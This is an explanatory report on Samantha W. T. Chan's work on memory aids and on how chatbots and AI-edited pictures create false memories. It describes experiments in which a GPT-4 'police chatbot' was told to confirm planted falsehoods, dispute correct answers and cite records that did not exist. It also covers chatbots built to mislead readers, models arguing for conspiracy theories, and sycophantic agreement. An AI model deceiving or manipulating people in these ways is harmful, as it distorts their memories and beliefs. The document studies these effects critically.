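# Samantha W. T. Chan on chatbots, false memories and well-being

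## Chan's memory aids and the psychology of false memory

Samantha W. T. Chan is a researcher in human-computer interaction who works with teams to build devices, many of them wearable, that help people remember. Chan has also co-written five studies of how AI systems may affect their users. Three are experiments on false memories, which are recollections of things that did not happen or that happened differently. The other two concern loneliness and emotional dependence among users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT.

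Chan is an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Chan earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the Singapore University of Technology and Design in 2016 and a doctorate in bioengineering at the University of Auckland in 2022, according to NTU Singapore's *Faculty at CCDS*. Chan then held a postdoctoral fellowship in Pattie Maes's Fluid Interfaces group at the MIT Media Lab, whose page *Samantha Chan* lists Chan as a past member and former research affiliate.

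### KinVoices

In *KinVoices*, an earlier project on trust, Chan, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2021) asked how people respond when a voice assistant speaks in the voice of someone they know. In surveys and interviews, 25 users described the synthetic voices of friends and family as more engaging, persuasive and safe than the usual assistant voices, but also eerier. The team then placed a version built on Amazon's Alexa in three households for two weeks, where it read out reminders people had set in the voice of a friend or relative.

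These are impressions from a small group, and a voice that people call persuasive may not change what they believe. Still, the team saw persuasiveness as a benefit. On Prototypes for Humanity's page *KinVoice*, they promise "a more convincing and agreeable listening experience" that users are more likely to attend to, which is useful when the reminder is correct. The papers on both of Chan's later memory aids suggest that familiar voices could be added.

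### Memoro

Memoro, Latin for "I remember", supplies forgotten facts during a conversation. In *Memoro* (2024), Zulfikar, Chan and Maes describe how they built it from a headset, a phone or laptop, and a large language model, the kind of AI system that produces a chatbot's replies. The headset's microphone picks up speech continuously, and software turns it into text. Memoro uses the latest 75 characters, roughly a sentence or two, as the current context. It stores older text in blocks, each with a time stamp and an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents what the text means. Memoro searches these blocks by meaning, so a question about a "place for working out" can retrieve a remark about a gym.

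When memory fails, the wearer presses a button and asks a question in what the team calls Query Mode. The question can be as short as "What was the third thing?" because the software already has the context. The software finds the ten stored blocks closest in meaning to the question and context, sorts them chronologically, and passes them to the language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which writes an answer. A second pass through the model removes unneeded words. The wearer hears the result through a bone-conduction headset, which leaves the ears open to the conversation.

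Queryless Mode lets users retrieve a memory without asking a question. For example, a shopper says "I have bought eggs and bread but need to buy" and presses the button. The model guesses what the shopper is trying to recall and searches the stored memories, and the headset plays "Bananas".

Twenty people aged 18 to 32 tried the system in a laboratory. They heard a two-minute introduction to an invented person, with too many details to remember easily, did some arithmetic as a distraction, and then talked about that person with a researcher. Each participant did this under four conditions: no device, a plain language-model assistant that needed full questions and gave full answers, and Memoro's two modes. Answers averaged 115 characters with the plain assistant and 17 in Query Mode. On a 100-point scale, participants rated their confidence in their recall at 43 without a device, 80 in Query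 Mode and 77 in Queryless Mode. Their ratings of attention, eye contact and how relaxed they felt did not differ significantly, but they felt less natural with any of the devices than without one.

Those confidence figures are self-ratings, and the team did not score how many facts each person got right. It defended this choice by citing research in which people who trust their memory more also tend to perform better. The researchers did score the device's answers, which were wrong 6.7% of the time in Query Mode and 23.5% of the time in Queryless Mode, where the model often inferred the wrong question. When one participant was trying to recall the surname of an author called Ursula, the model inferred a question about hobbies and interests.

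The error rate more than tripled from one mode to the other, but confidence hardly changed, and half the participants liked the less accurate mode best. This may be because some errors were easy to notice. Zulfikar and colleagues report that participants could spot wrong answers and ask again, and an answer about hobbies is obviously wrong when the question was about a surname. A plausible but wrong surname would be harder to catch.

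MIT Media Lab's project page *Memoro* describes a ten-day field study of a later version of the device, which ten people aged 60 to 86 wore in daily life. The study produced more than 140 hours of recorded speech. Participants stopped seeing the constant recording as an intrusion and came to see it as part of the help.

### MemPal

MemPal is meant to help older adults find lost objects at home. Maniar, Chan and colleagues (*MemPal*, 2025) designed it after interviewing caregivers, physicians and older people. The user first walks through the house with the camera on, naming each room aloud. A phone on a neck mount then films what the user's hands are doing. When hands come into view, a vision model writes a short note of the object, the activity and the surroundings, and the software adds the room and the time. The system saves these notes as a text diary and keeps no pictures.

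To find something, the user asks, "Pal, where are my keys?" The software searches the diary for the latest entry that mentions keys or, if there is none, for the entries closest in meaning. A voice then names the room and what is nearby. If the diary has no relevant entry, the software is meant to reply, "I'm not sure."

The team tested the system with 15 people aged 62 to 96 in their own homes. Each person put 20 everyday objects around the house, half of them hidden, and about 40 minutes later had up to three minutes to find each one. They looked for a third of the objects without help, a third with MemPal's spoken answers, and a third with the camera's last image of the object shown on a laptop. They found 81% of the objects unaided, 97% with the spoken answers and 95% with the images. They searched about 1.1 rooms per object with either kind of help and 1.9 without.

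But the 97% figure excludes the 28% of trials in which MemPal gave a wrong answer. Maniar and colleagues excluded them to measure the value of correct help, which is reasonable but doesn't show how much MemPal would help a buyer overall. With all trials included, the increase in objects found compared with no help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054, where the usual cut-off is .05), but the reduction in rooms searched remained significant. The team left the question of how long-term over-reliance on MemPal affects memory to future research.

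The focus on correct help is common in this field. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a newer voice-based memory assistant, groups Memoro and MemPal with similar devices and observes that their makers evaluated the interaction, meaning what the assistant says and when. How a wrong answer affects the user's own memory is a separate question, which psychologists began studying long before language models existed.

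### How suggestion changes a memory

Memoro and MemPal look up a stored record, whereas people rebuild an event each time they recall it, using what they took in at the time and whatever else seems to fit. The review *Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories* traces many errors to this rebuilding. It involves source monitoring, which means working out whether a detail comes from the event itself, another event, imagination or something another person said. Memories don't reliably show where their details came from, so people make mistakes, such as "remembering" having seen something they only heard about afterwards.

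In what psychologists call the misinformation effect, misleading information received after an event changes a person's memory of it. *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation* describes the three stages of the usual experiment. Participants first see or read about an event. Later they get a description of it or questions about it, which for some participants include false details. Finally, everyone takes a memory test, and the researchers compare the misled group with the rest.

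Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer ran the best-known early study of this kind in 1974. They showed people films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going, changing only the verb in the question. According to *Visual memory*, the average estimate was 32 miles per hour with "contacted", 34 with "hit", 38 with "bumped", 39 with "collided" and 41 with "smashed".

The speed estimates alone are weak evidence about memory, because a person who is unsure may simply take the verb as a hint about what number to give. The researchers found stronger evidence a week later, when they asked about broken glass. *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form of involuntary autobiographical memories* recounts that the wording of the earlier question affected how many people recalled seeing broken glass, though the film had shown none. The speed question hadn't mentioned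 glass, so people had apparently reconstructed a more violent crash, in which glass would be likely to break.

The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013), in *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, followed 249 Dutch soldiers who served in Afghanistan. Two months after the deployment, an interviewer slipped in information about an incident that had never happened. Seven months later, 26% reported having experienced it, although they had said at the interview that they had not.

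In 1995, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tested whether suggestion could plant a memory of an entire event, in the study known as "Lost in the Mall". They gave 24 people accounts of four childhood events, three true ones supplied by relatives and an invented one about getting lost in a shopping mall. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* reports that six people (25%) came to remember the invented event. In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with a much larger group and found that 35% did. They also showed participants' accounts to mock jurors, who were very likely to believe that the event had happened.

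Researchers dispute what the 35% represents. *Is It Time To Leave The Shopping Mall Behind* (2025) points out that only 8% of the participants had what Murphy and colleagues coded as a full false memory, while the other 27% had a partial one. In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin rechecked the transcripts for six core details of the suggested story and found that people recalled fewer than two on average. Of those coded as having a full false memory, 20% did not recall being lost at all, nor did 58% of those with a partial one. Some may also have been describing a real event. Andrews and Brewin concluded that the true rate was closer to 4%. The reply, *Still Lost in the Mall*, rejects that conclusion, arguing that memory is reconstructive.

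The reply is partly right, since real memories are also patchy and nobody requires six details of them. But a person who does not recall being lost is a poor example of someone who remembers it, and the 35% is best read as covering everything from a vague belief to a vivid scene. The argument does not undermine the misinformation effect itself. Altering a detail of something a person witnessed is much easier to demonstrate than planting a whole childhood episode. It is also the closer model for an AI system that questions a witness, as in the experiment Chan and other MIT researchers reported in 2024.

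### When the record is wrong

The suggestions in these studies came from another person or from a researcher's text. Suggestions from a memory aid could distort memory more, because its owner treats it as their own record.

In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (2019), Risko, Kelly and colleagues gave people information to remember and let them save it in an external store, much as one writes a shopping list. On one trial the researchers secretly changed the store, and people rarely noticed. When the change was an added item, people often falsely remembered it as part of the original information. Kelly has since reported that people who expect their stored information to be available remember markedly less of it unaided than people who have been told it will not be, which leaves them with less to check the record against.

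A language-model memory aid can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. The Memoro paper warns that the model can make up answers that are not in its stored data. It also draws on retrieval research, which found that recalling some details strengthens them and weakens related details that are not recalled. A device that selects which details to bring back could therefore reshape a memory even if every answer were true. Zulfikar and colleagues write that such interfaces may contribute to the "unintended altering and manipulation" of memories.

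MemPal's designers also proposed that physicians use its activity diary as objective data, because caregivers and clinicians had told them that patients with memory trouble often misremember and fill the gaps with things that never happened. An accurate log would help, but if the log were wrong, a patient who correctly remembered leaving the ring in the kitchen would have to dispute a record that everyone else trusted more. Neither the Memoro test nor the MemPal test examined whether the system's wrong answers led people to form false memories. Chan co-wrote other studies that tested this effect with chatbots and AI-edited pictures.

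## The 2024 experiment with chatbots that question witnesses

A police officer who asks leading questions can change what a witness remembers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot can do the same, and whether it distorts memory more when it comments on the witness's answers. The paper lists Chan first of six authors and credits Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and Aditya Suri with equal contributions. Those three designed the experiment, and Maes and Loftus supervised it. Suri's web page *AI and False Memories* describes the work as a bachelor's thesis for which Suri led the software development.

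### The procedure

The team recruited 200 English-speaking adults through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and told them the study was about what happens when people view video coverage of a crime. Participants watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a supermarket, which they could not pause. They then rated their emotions and played Pac-Man for a few minutes as a distraction. After that, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four versions of the experiment.

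The control group went on to the memory test without any questioning. The survey group first filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions. Twenty were ordinary questions, such as whether a security guard was present. The other five were misleading, because each mentioned something that was not in the video: a car, a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie or a tattoo.

The remaining two groups answered the same 25 questions in a chat window, where the team introduced the interviewer as an "AI police chatbot". The pre-scripted chatbot asked each question, waited for a reply and moved on. The generative chatbot also used OpenAI's GPT-4 to comment on each reply in up to 60 words. The questions were fixed, although Fortune, in a passage quoted by MIT News, attributed the chatbot's power to its ability to "shape each question based on the previous answers".

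After another short distraction, everyone took a memory test of 25 new questions. Five of these were critical questions, which asked about the false details. A week later, 194 of the 200 took the same test again.

### From a suggested car to a false memory

In the video the robbers arrive on foot, but the misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". A participant trying to remember a camera has little reason to dispute that there was a car. Loftus told The Atlantic, for its article *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory, whether a person or an AI does it.

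The form and the pre-scripted chatbot did not respond to a participant's yes or no answer, but the generative chatbot did. In one exchange, it had mentioned the car three times by the end of its reply. After the participant typed "yes", it called the answer correct, repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

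In the memory test, participants then answered the question "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). The researchers counted any answer above 4 as a false memory and subtracted 4 from it to get a confidence score, so a 5 scored 1 and a 7 scored 3.

This is a fairly loose test of memory. A 5 is only a leaning towards yes, and someone who believed the chatbot might answer yes without remembering any car. The wording "Did you see" makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. Another participant told the generative chatbot, correctly, that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. It replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the detail. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo, but may have been deferring to a police record rather than describing a new memory.

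### How many false memories

The table gives the average number of false memories per person, out of a possible five.

| Condition | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Pre-scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The study's best-known figure, 36.4%, is 1.82 divided by five. It is the share of the generative group's answers to the critical questions that were false memories. The paper's abstract reports this correctly, but its results section and Suri's page both describe it as a share of participants.

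The share of people with at least one false memory was much higher. By the researchers' definition, at least two-thirds of those who talked to the generative chatbot had one or more. The share cannot be smaller than the square of the average number of false memories per person divided by the average of the squared numbers. The paper gives a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores were spread) of 1.24 for this group, which makes that fraction about 3.31 divided by 4.85, or 68%.

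On the same day, the generative group had about 3.4 times as many false memories as the control group. A week later it had 1.8 times as many, because the control group's average had nearly doubled while the generative group's had barely changed. Chan and colleagues infer from the generative group's steady average that false memories induced by chatbots may be more stable, perhaps because the conversation fixed them more firmly. But a steady average doesn't show that the same people kept the same false memories.

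Forgetting is one likely reason why people who had not been misled formed more false memories over a week. Another is the memory test itself, in which everyone had answered questions about a car, a knife and a tattoo. A week later these details would seem familiar, and some people may have made a source-monitoring error, remembering them from the video instead of the test.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered predictions that the generative chatbot would produce more false memories than either the survey or the pre-scripted chatbot. Both predictions held on the first day (p = .012 and p = .040). After a week, neither difference was statistically significant (p = .15 and p = .10), and only the difference between the generative and control groups remained significant. The evidence that a generative chatbot misleads people more than the same questions on a form therefore comes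 from a test taken minutes after the conversation.

### How confident people were

Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high in the generative group (1.02) as in the control group (0.48). The survey and pre-scripted groups scored 0.84 and 0.81, and neither differed significantly from the generative group.

These averages are hard to interpret. Anyone with a false memory scored at least 1, so an average below 1 must include people with no false memories, counted as zero. The paper's standard errors imply that the control group's average covers about 44 people. That group had only 27 false memories in total (0.54 times 50), so at least 17 of the 44 people must have been counted as zero.

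A group could therefore score higher because more of its members had a false memory, even if those members were no surer of it. The published averages don't distinguish this from greater confidence. This also applies to the result after a week, when the generative group's score of 1.12 was still significantly above the control group's 0.68. Confidence in true memories did not differ significantly between the conditions at either time.

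### What the comments did

Chan and colleagues offer several explanations for the generative chatbot's effect. Confirmation may make a doubtful answer feel certain. They cite a 2001 experiment in which confirming feedback increased false memories in witness interviews. Repetition may also contribute, because people who encounter a suggestion several times in different contexts find it harder to work out where it came from. The chatbot's invented elaborations, such as the footage of the getaway car, could also tie the false detail to things the person did see.

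The team also suggests that people may pay more attention to a conversation than to a form, or may defer to an AI that seems to have authority. The experiment gives little support to either idea. Participants who used the pre-scripted chatbot also conversed with an "AI police chatbot", but they did not form significantly more false memories than those who used the form (p = .59). Participants' ratings of the AI's trustworthiness also did not predict how many false memories they formed. Groups of 50 are too small to rule out a modest effect, but the generative chatbot's comments probably caused most of the additional false memories it produced.

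The researchers had told GPT-4 how to make these comments. It was to confirm an answer that was correct or matched one of the five planted details, with phrases such as "in line with the evidence", and dispute any other answer with phrases such as "not consistent with what most people said". This would have made the chatbot look well informed on the 20 ordinary questions, but it meant confirming false answers and disputing correct ones on the misleading questions.

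Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with the user instead of saying what is true, is therefore only a partial explanation. Chan and colleagues call it a critical factor, and it fits the exchange about the car. But in the exchange about the tattoo, a sycophantic chatbot would have accepted the participant's doubts, and this one overrode them by citing records that did not exist.

Ordinary chatbots tend to agree with users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science in 2026, found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a popular chatbot's default replies made people who were trying to discover a rule more confident, but no closer to finding it. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes an AI interviewer whose developers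 put much of their effort into making it question people and withhold agreement. An off-the-shelf model used by police might therefore give witnesses some confirming feedback without being instructed to, but it would be much less likely to insist on five specific falsehoods.

The experiment also lacked the comparisons that would show what a language model adds. No participants talked to a human interviewer who made the same comments as GPT-4, a pre-scripted chatbot that gave stock replies such as "That matches our records", or GPT-4 with neutral instructions. Because the questions were yes-or-no, two stock replies for each would have covered most answers.

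GPT-4 could respond to an unexpected answer like "I'm not sure" and make up plausible details. These abilities may well have strengthened the effect, though the study cannot show by how much. The study shows that false confirmation from a chatbot distorts people's reports of what they saw, which is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. Loftus's explanation does not depend on AI. She told The Atlantic that any comment on people's answers will influence them, and that a positive comment makes them more likely to accept the answer, "true or false".

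Pataranutaporn made a broader claim in the same article, that a model's hallucinations (false statements it produces by mistake) "can make us hallucinate as well". MIT Media Lab's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* reproduces the passage. The claim is plausible, but this experiment did not test it, because the researchers chose the five false details themselves.

### Who formed more false memories

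The team's remaining registered prediction was that age, gender and education would affect people's susceptibility to false memories. None of them had a significant effect, but people formed significantly more false memories if they had more experience with AI, less experience with chatbots, or more interest in crime investigations. Chan and colleagues count this as support for their prediction because some individual differences mattered, but these were not the ones they had named.

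Oddly, experience with AI and experience with chatbots had opposite effects. The researchers suggest that people who know AI in general may still be unaware of how chatbots go wrong. The result could also be a statistical artifact. People with one kind of experience probably tend to have the other, so a model that includes both has to estimate their separate effects from people who have only one, and there may be few of them.

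The model estimated 17 effects at once, and at the usual cut-off about one in 20 would look significant by chance. The two results on experience remain significant after a correction for this, but the one on interest in crime (p = .012) does not. The published model also has no term for whether a trait mattered more with one kind of interviewer than another. The people it identifies as forming more false memories may therefore not be the people whom the generative chatbot affected most.

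### Later studies of AI interviewers

These questions have become more practical since 2024. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) lists writing questions for witnesses and drafting their statements among the police tasks for language models. A review of the criminal courts in England and Wales proposed that police use AI more, including in interviews, and a year later, in June 2026, the UK government launched a national centre for AI in policing.

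There appears to be no published direct replication of the 2024 experiment. The closest work is ongoing research by Milne and May, two specialists in police interviewing. In *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, they report that sycophantic AI systems that validate and elaborate on people's accounts can significantly reduce the accuracy of their recall and increase their errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect can't yet be compared with the MIT result.

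A chatbot that asks neutral questions can help memory. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, showed 90 people a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third described it to a human interviewer and a third to ChatCharlie, a chatbot with fixed questions and no language model. The rest gave no early account. A week later, a human interviewer questioned everyone in depth. People who had used ChatCharlie recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 52 for those who had spoken to a person and 38 for those who had given no early account. The ChatCharlie group's details were also more accurate than those of the group with no early account (89% against 85%).

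ChatCharlie resembles the MIT team's pre-scripted chatbot, which also asked fixed questions and did not comment on the answers. The MIT chatbot increased false memories because its questions contained false details, so the chat format is not harmful in itself. ChatCharlie probably works by having witnesses recall an event soon afterwards, which helps to stabilize the memory. Dando and Adam showed that an early account protects against forgetting, but they did not test whether it also protects against suggestion, because they did not give participants misleading information afterwards.

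Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, tested whether a language model can be made to question people in this neutral way. Their 28 participants watched a 36-second robbery video and then wrote a witness statement with GPT-4's help. Thirteen used the standard model, and the other 15 used a version instructed to follow a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. If a participant mentioned a vehicle, this version might ask what color it was, but it avoided asking whether it was red. This is almost the reverse of the MIT procedure, in which the interviewer brought up the car.

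An hour later, both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on a test of the facts. But the protocol seemed to help people judge their own memories. In the protocol group, people who felt they understood the event more clearly also tended to remember more of it (a correlation of .55). In the other group, people who felt this way tended instead to trust GPT-4's output more (.66). The other group also judged the intruder more harshly. With so few people, these patterns are only suggestive. Because everyone used GPT-4, the study cannot show whether either version was better or worse than writing a statement alone.

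Instructing a chatbot to ask open questions doesn't always work. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) had 78 children aged six to eight watch a short video and then answer questions written by either ChatGPT (the older GPT-3.5 model) or untrained university students. Both were instructed to use open questions, such as "Tell me what happened", which let children answer in their own words. But 63% of ChatGPT's questions were closed, meaning they asked for a yes or no or offered a choice of answers, and only one question in all its interviews was fully open. The students did little better, with 58% of their questions closed.

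The children gave ChatGPT less false information overall, but it asked fewer than half as many questions as the students did, and the amount of false information per question did not differ significantly. ChatGPT got about twice as many distinct correct details per question. A follow-up, *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), again found more correct details per question but also more errors about central details, and cautioned against letting such systems conduct interviews by themselves.

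AI can also affect memory after the interview, when someone reads the paperwork. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about it. They say in their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, that errors in such a report can distort people's memory of the incident, and that the two safeguards they tested, including actively reviewing the report, gave only partial protection.

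## AI-edited pictures, misleading chatbots and the argument about manipulation

The chatbot in the 2024 witness experiment introduced falsehoods through its questions. Chan and most of the same team then ran two more experiments, in which the falsehoods came from an edited picture or from a chatbot discussing an article. Based on these results, the researchers argue that people could use AI to manipulate what others believe.

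### False memories from edited pictures

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, gave 200 American adults two minutes to look at 24 pictures, including a wedding, views from a trip and politicians shaking hands. Participants played Pac-Man for two minutes and then looked at a second set, labeled as AI-enhanced. The researchers had told them they would be giving feedback on a photo filter, so they had little reason to expect a memory test.

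About 50 people saw the original pictures again. A second group saw the 24 pictures after the team had altered 12 of them with Adobe Photoshop's AI, for instance by adding a military vehicle or changing a runner's ethnicity. The other two groups saw five-second videos that an AI tool had generated from either the original or the edited pictures.

The test had one question about each original picture, such as whether the participant remembered a military presence. As a reminder, participants saw a copy of the picture with the key detail masked. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. The table gives the results for the 12 pictures that had edited versions, and its last three columns show the share of wrong answers for each type of edit.

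| Second set | False memories (out of 12) | Confidence in them | People | Objects | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 2.27 | 4.54 | 19% | 16% | 10% |
| Videos of original pictures | 2.84 | 4.38 | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| Edited pictures | 3.76 | 5.03 | 42% | 21% | 25% |
| Videos of edited pictures | 4.64 | 5.41 | 45% | 37% | 33% |

People who saw videos of edited pictures had 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group, and those who saw the edited stills had about 1.7 times as many. Both differences were statistically significant. Videos of the original pictures made no significant difference, so the false content mattered more than the movement. The groups did equally well on the 12 pictures that the team had not edited, which is good evidence that the edits caused the errors.

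Confidence in false memories was 1.19 times the control level among people who saw videos of edited pictures, but this result is less reliable. Scores varied much more in the two groups that saw no edits, perhaps because the team scored people with no false memories as zero, as it seems to have done in the witness experiment. Six zeros in a group of 50 would lower an average of 5.2 to about 4.6, close to the control group's score, so much of the apparent increase may not reflect greater confidence.

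Edits to people produced the most false memories, but edits to the surroundings, such as the time of day, produced the largest increase over the control group. The paper reports that increase as 2.2 times, but its averages give 3.5. The percentages also appear to come from only three pictures of each type, so a different choice of pictures could easily change the ranking.

Younger people formed more false memories. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call this effect small, but their estimate implies that a person 30 years younger would have nearly one more false memory out of 12, compared with the one and a half added by the edited stills.

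### Deepfakes and people's own photographs

Pataranutaporn and colleagues distinguish these edits, which change part of a real picture, from deepfakes, which they describe as wholly fabricated recordings, often made to deceive. They expect people to be warier of an obvious fake than of a slight change to something they remember. People can also edit pictures without intending to deceive, since phones now include AI editing tools as standard. Google's Best Take, for example, combines the best parts of several shots.

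The distinction is less clear for the study's most effective material, which was video generated by software from a doctored still image. The team believed it was the first to test whether manipulated video creates false memories. However, *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 papers, lists a 2021 experiment by Murphy and Flynn that compared misinformation in text, in text with a photograph and in deepfakes.

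The pictures also belonged to strangers. Someone who attended a wedding can compare an altered photograph with hours of memories and ask the other guests. But people look at their own photographs repeatedly over many years and have little reason to suspect them. The paper cites an older study in which half the participants developed a complete or partial false memory after seeing a fake photograph from their childhood. They had also gone through three interviews with guided imagery exercises, so the photograph was not the only influence. An edited family picture could plausibly change a detail of a faded memory, but the experiment gives much less reason to think it could rewrite the memory of an important recent event.

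People who edit their own pictures know what they changed, at least at first, but the researchers suspect that they may later forget. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) lends this some support. In that study, 184 people tried to recall after a week which of their ideas and texts they had produced with AI, and they misremembered.

### A chatbot that misleads on purpose

The third experiment, in *Slip Through the Chat* by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), tested chatbots designed to mislead people. Hedrih (2026) describes the procedure in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. Each of 180 people read one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. The researchers then distracted them briefly and assigned 36 people to each of five conditions. The control group did nothing further. Two groups read a summary written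 by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two discussed the article with that model. One summary and one chatbot presented only true points, while the others mixed in false ones.

An unsigned blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, quotes a reply from the misleading chatbot. The chatbot mentioned rumors that security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked the participant about the balance between security and privacy. As with the robbers' car, the falsehood was background to a question about something else.

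Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article. Ten of the points had appeared, and five were false. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. According to the blog post, their false memories were 2.92 times the control level, though that figure is secondhand.

The group given the misleading summary averaged somewhat more false memories, but the experiment did not establish that misleading summaries cause them. The paper's abstract says that the summary "increased false memory occurrence", but uses the word "significantly" only for the chatbot. That is compatible with Hedrih's report that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

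### From distorted memory to manipulation

The researchers make their wider argument partly in the papers and partly in interviews. It has four steps:

1. People seldom doubt their own memories.
2. Conversation distorts memory more than static text does.
3. AI makes this distortion cheap and widespread.
4. Someone could therefore use AI to manipulate what people believe.

Pataranutaporn told the Bloomberg columnist F. D. Flam that a manipulator doesn't need to build a fake *New York Times* website and only has to convince people that they once read something there. Flam's column, *AI doesn't just lie — it can make you believe it*, quotes Pataranutaporn as saying, "People don't usually question their own memory."

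That may be true in ordinary life, but the participants had little reason to question their memories. They were recalling strangers' pictures or an assigned article minutes later, with nothing at stake. In the article study, those who had talked to the misleading chatbot had more false memories but were also the least confident in what they remembered. The picture study did not test whether people would give up a false memory when someone corrected it.

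The article study best supports the claim about conversation, because the misleading chatbot harmed readers' memories more than the misleading summary did. But in the witness experiment, the chatbot's comments seemed to matter more than the chat format. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would have to give readers the same false statements, repeated equally often, in a plain text.

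It is hard to dispute that planting false memories now takes less work. Researchers in older studies doctored photographs by hand, and interviewers had to win each participant's trust, but software can now do much of this automatically. Loftus has studied "push polls", in which the pollster hides a false claim inside a question, and told Flam that it is chilling to consider how effectively AI might do this at scale.

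MIT Media Lab says AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity" to distort memory, but none of the three experiments compared AI with a human deceiver. The picture study's literature review cites an experiment in which a social robot's false information influenced people about as much as a human's did.

Low cost also doesn't guarantee influence. Hedrih points out that participants had only one source, the article, whereas people usually gather information from several and can check what matters to them. This objection is weaker for private events, because a person's only record of a conversation or a holiday may be a phone's photographs or a memory aid's log.

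The largest gap in the argument is between remembering a false detail and changing a belief or action. Someone can wrongly recall that an article mentioned surveillance grants and still not believe the rumor. Pataranutaporn and colleagues imagine a voter who attends a political rally and later sees pictures edited to make the crowd look bigger. The voter remembers a bigger crowd, concludes that the candidate is more popular, and shifts towards the apparent majority. The picture study tested something like the change in memory, but neither of the later steps.

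False memories can affect behavior, however. Flam describes work in which Loftus led people to believe that eggs or strawberry ice cream had once made them sick, and they then wanted those foods less. In court, a false memory can itself cause harm. The picture paper describes the case of Steve Titus, whom a court wrongly convicted of rape in 1980. The victim picked Titus from a photo lineup with little confidence, but was more certain by the trial, after suggestive identification procedures and further information from the police. The argument that false memories can be used to manipulate people is therefore strongest for testimony, where someone else acts on what the witness remembers.

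*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which a model argued for a conspiracy theory, or against it in comparison groups, and people rated their belief before and after. The models, which included standard GPT-4o and a version with its safeguards disabled, could convince people to believe the theories. They wrote an average of 820 to 2,580 words per conversation, depending on the study, while participants wrote about 120.

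Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, found that false explanations from AI changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. These experiments support the conclusion that AI can manipulate belief, but not the proposal that it does so by altering memories, because the models gave people reasons to believe something without first making them misremember an event. If a few minutes of argument can persuade people, a manipulator may have little need to alter their memories.

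There is less evidence about effects on what people do. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the original reviews said they would buy the product in 52% of cases, compared with 84% for those who read the summaries. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* attributes the difference to the summaries' more positive framing. The effect is large, but it is on stated intentions and does not involve false memory.

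### Labels and other remedies

Chan told New Scientist, in remarks quoted by MIT News, that the "worst part" is when "the user isn't aware" that a picture has been changed. Chan suggested working with companies on a way for users to say "I want to remember this as it was", or at least on a tag that identifies a doctored photo.

The picture study is a partial test of tags, because its second set of pictures carried a label and the edits still produced false memories. But every group saw the label, so the study cannot show how much worse the effect would have been without it, and it did not cover the unaware users Chan had in mind, who might be more vulnerable. The label also said only that AI had enhanced the pictures, not what it had changed.

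A warning is more likely to help if it tells people something new. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Some saw a label saying it was AI, some saw a notice that it intended to persuade them, and the rest saw neither. The label could add little, since 98% of those who saw neither already knew they were talking to a chatbot, but the notice reduced persuasion. Memory was unreliable here too, as 29.5% of people who saw no label reported seeing one.

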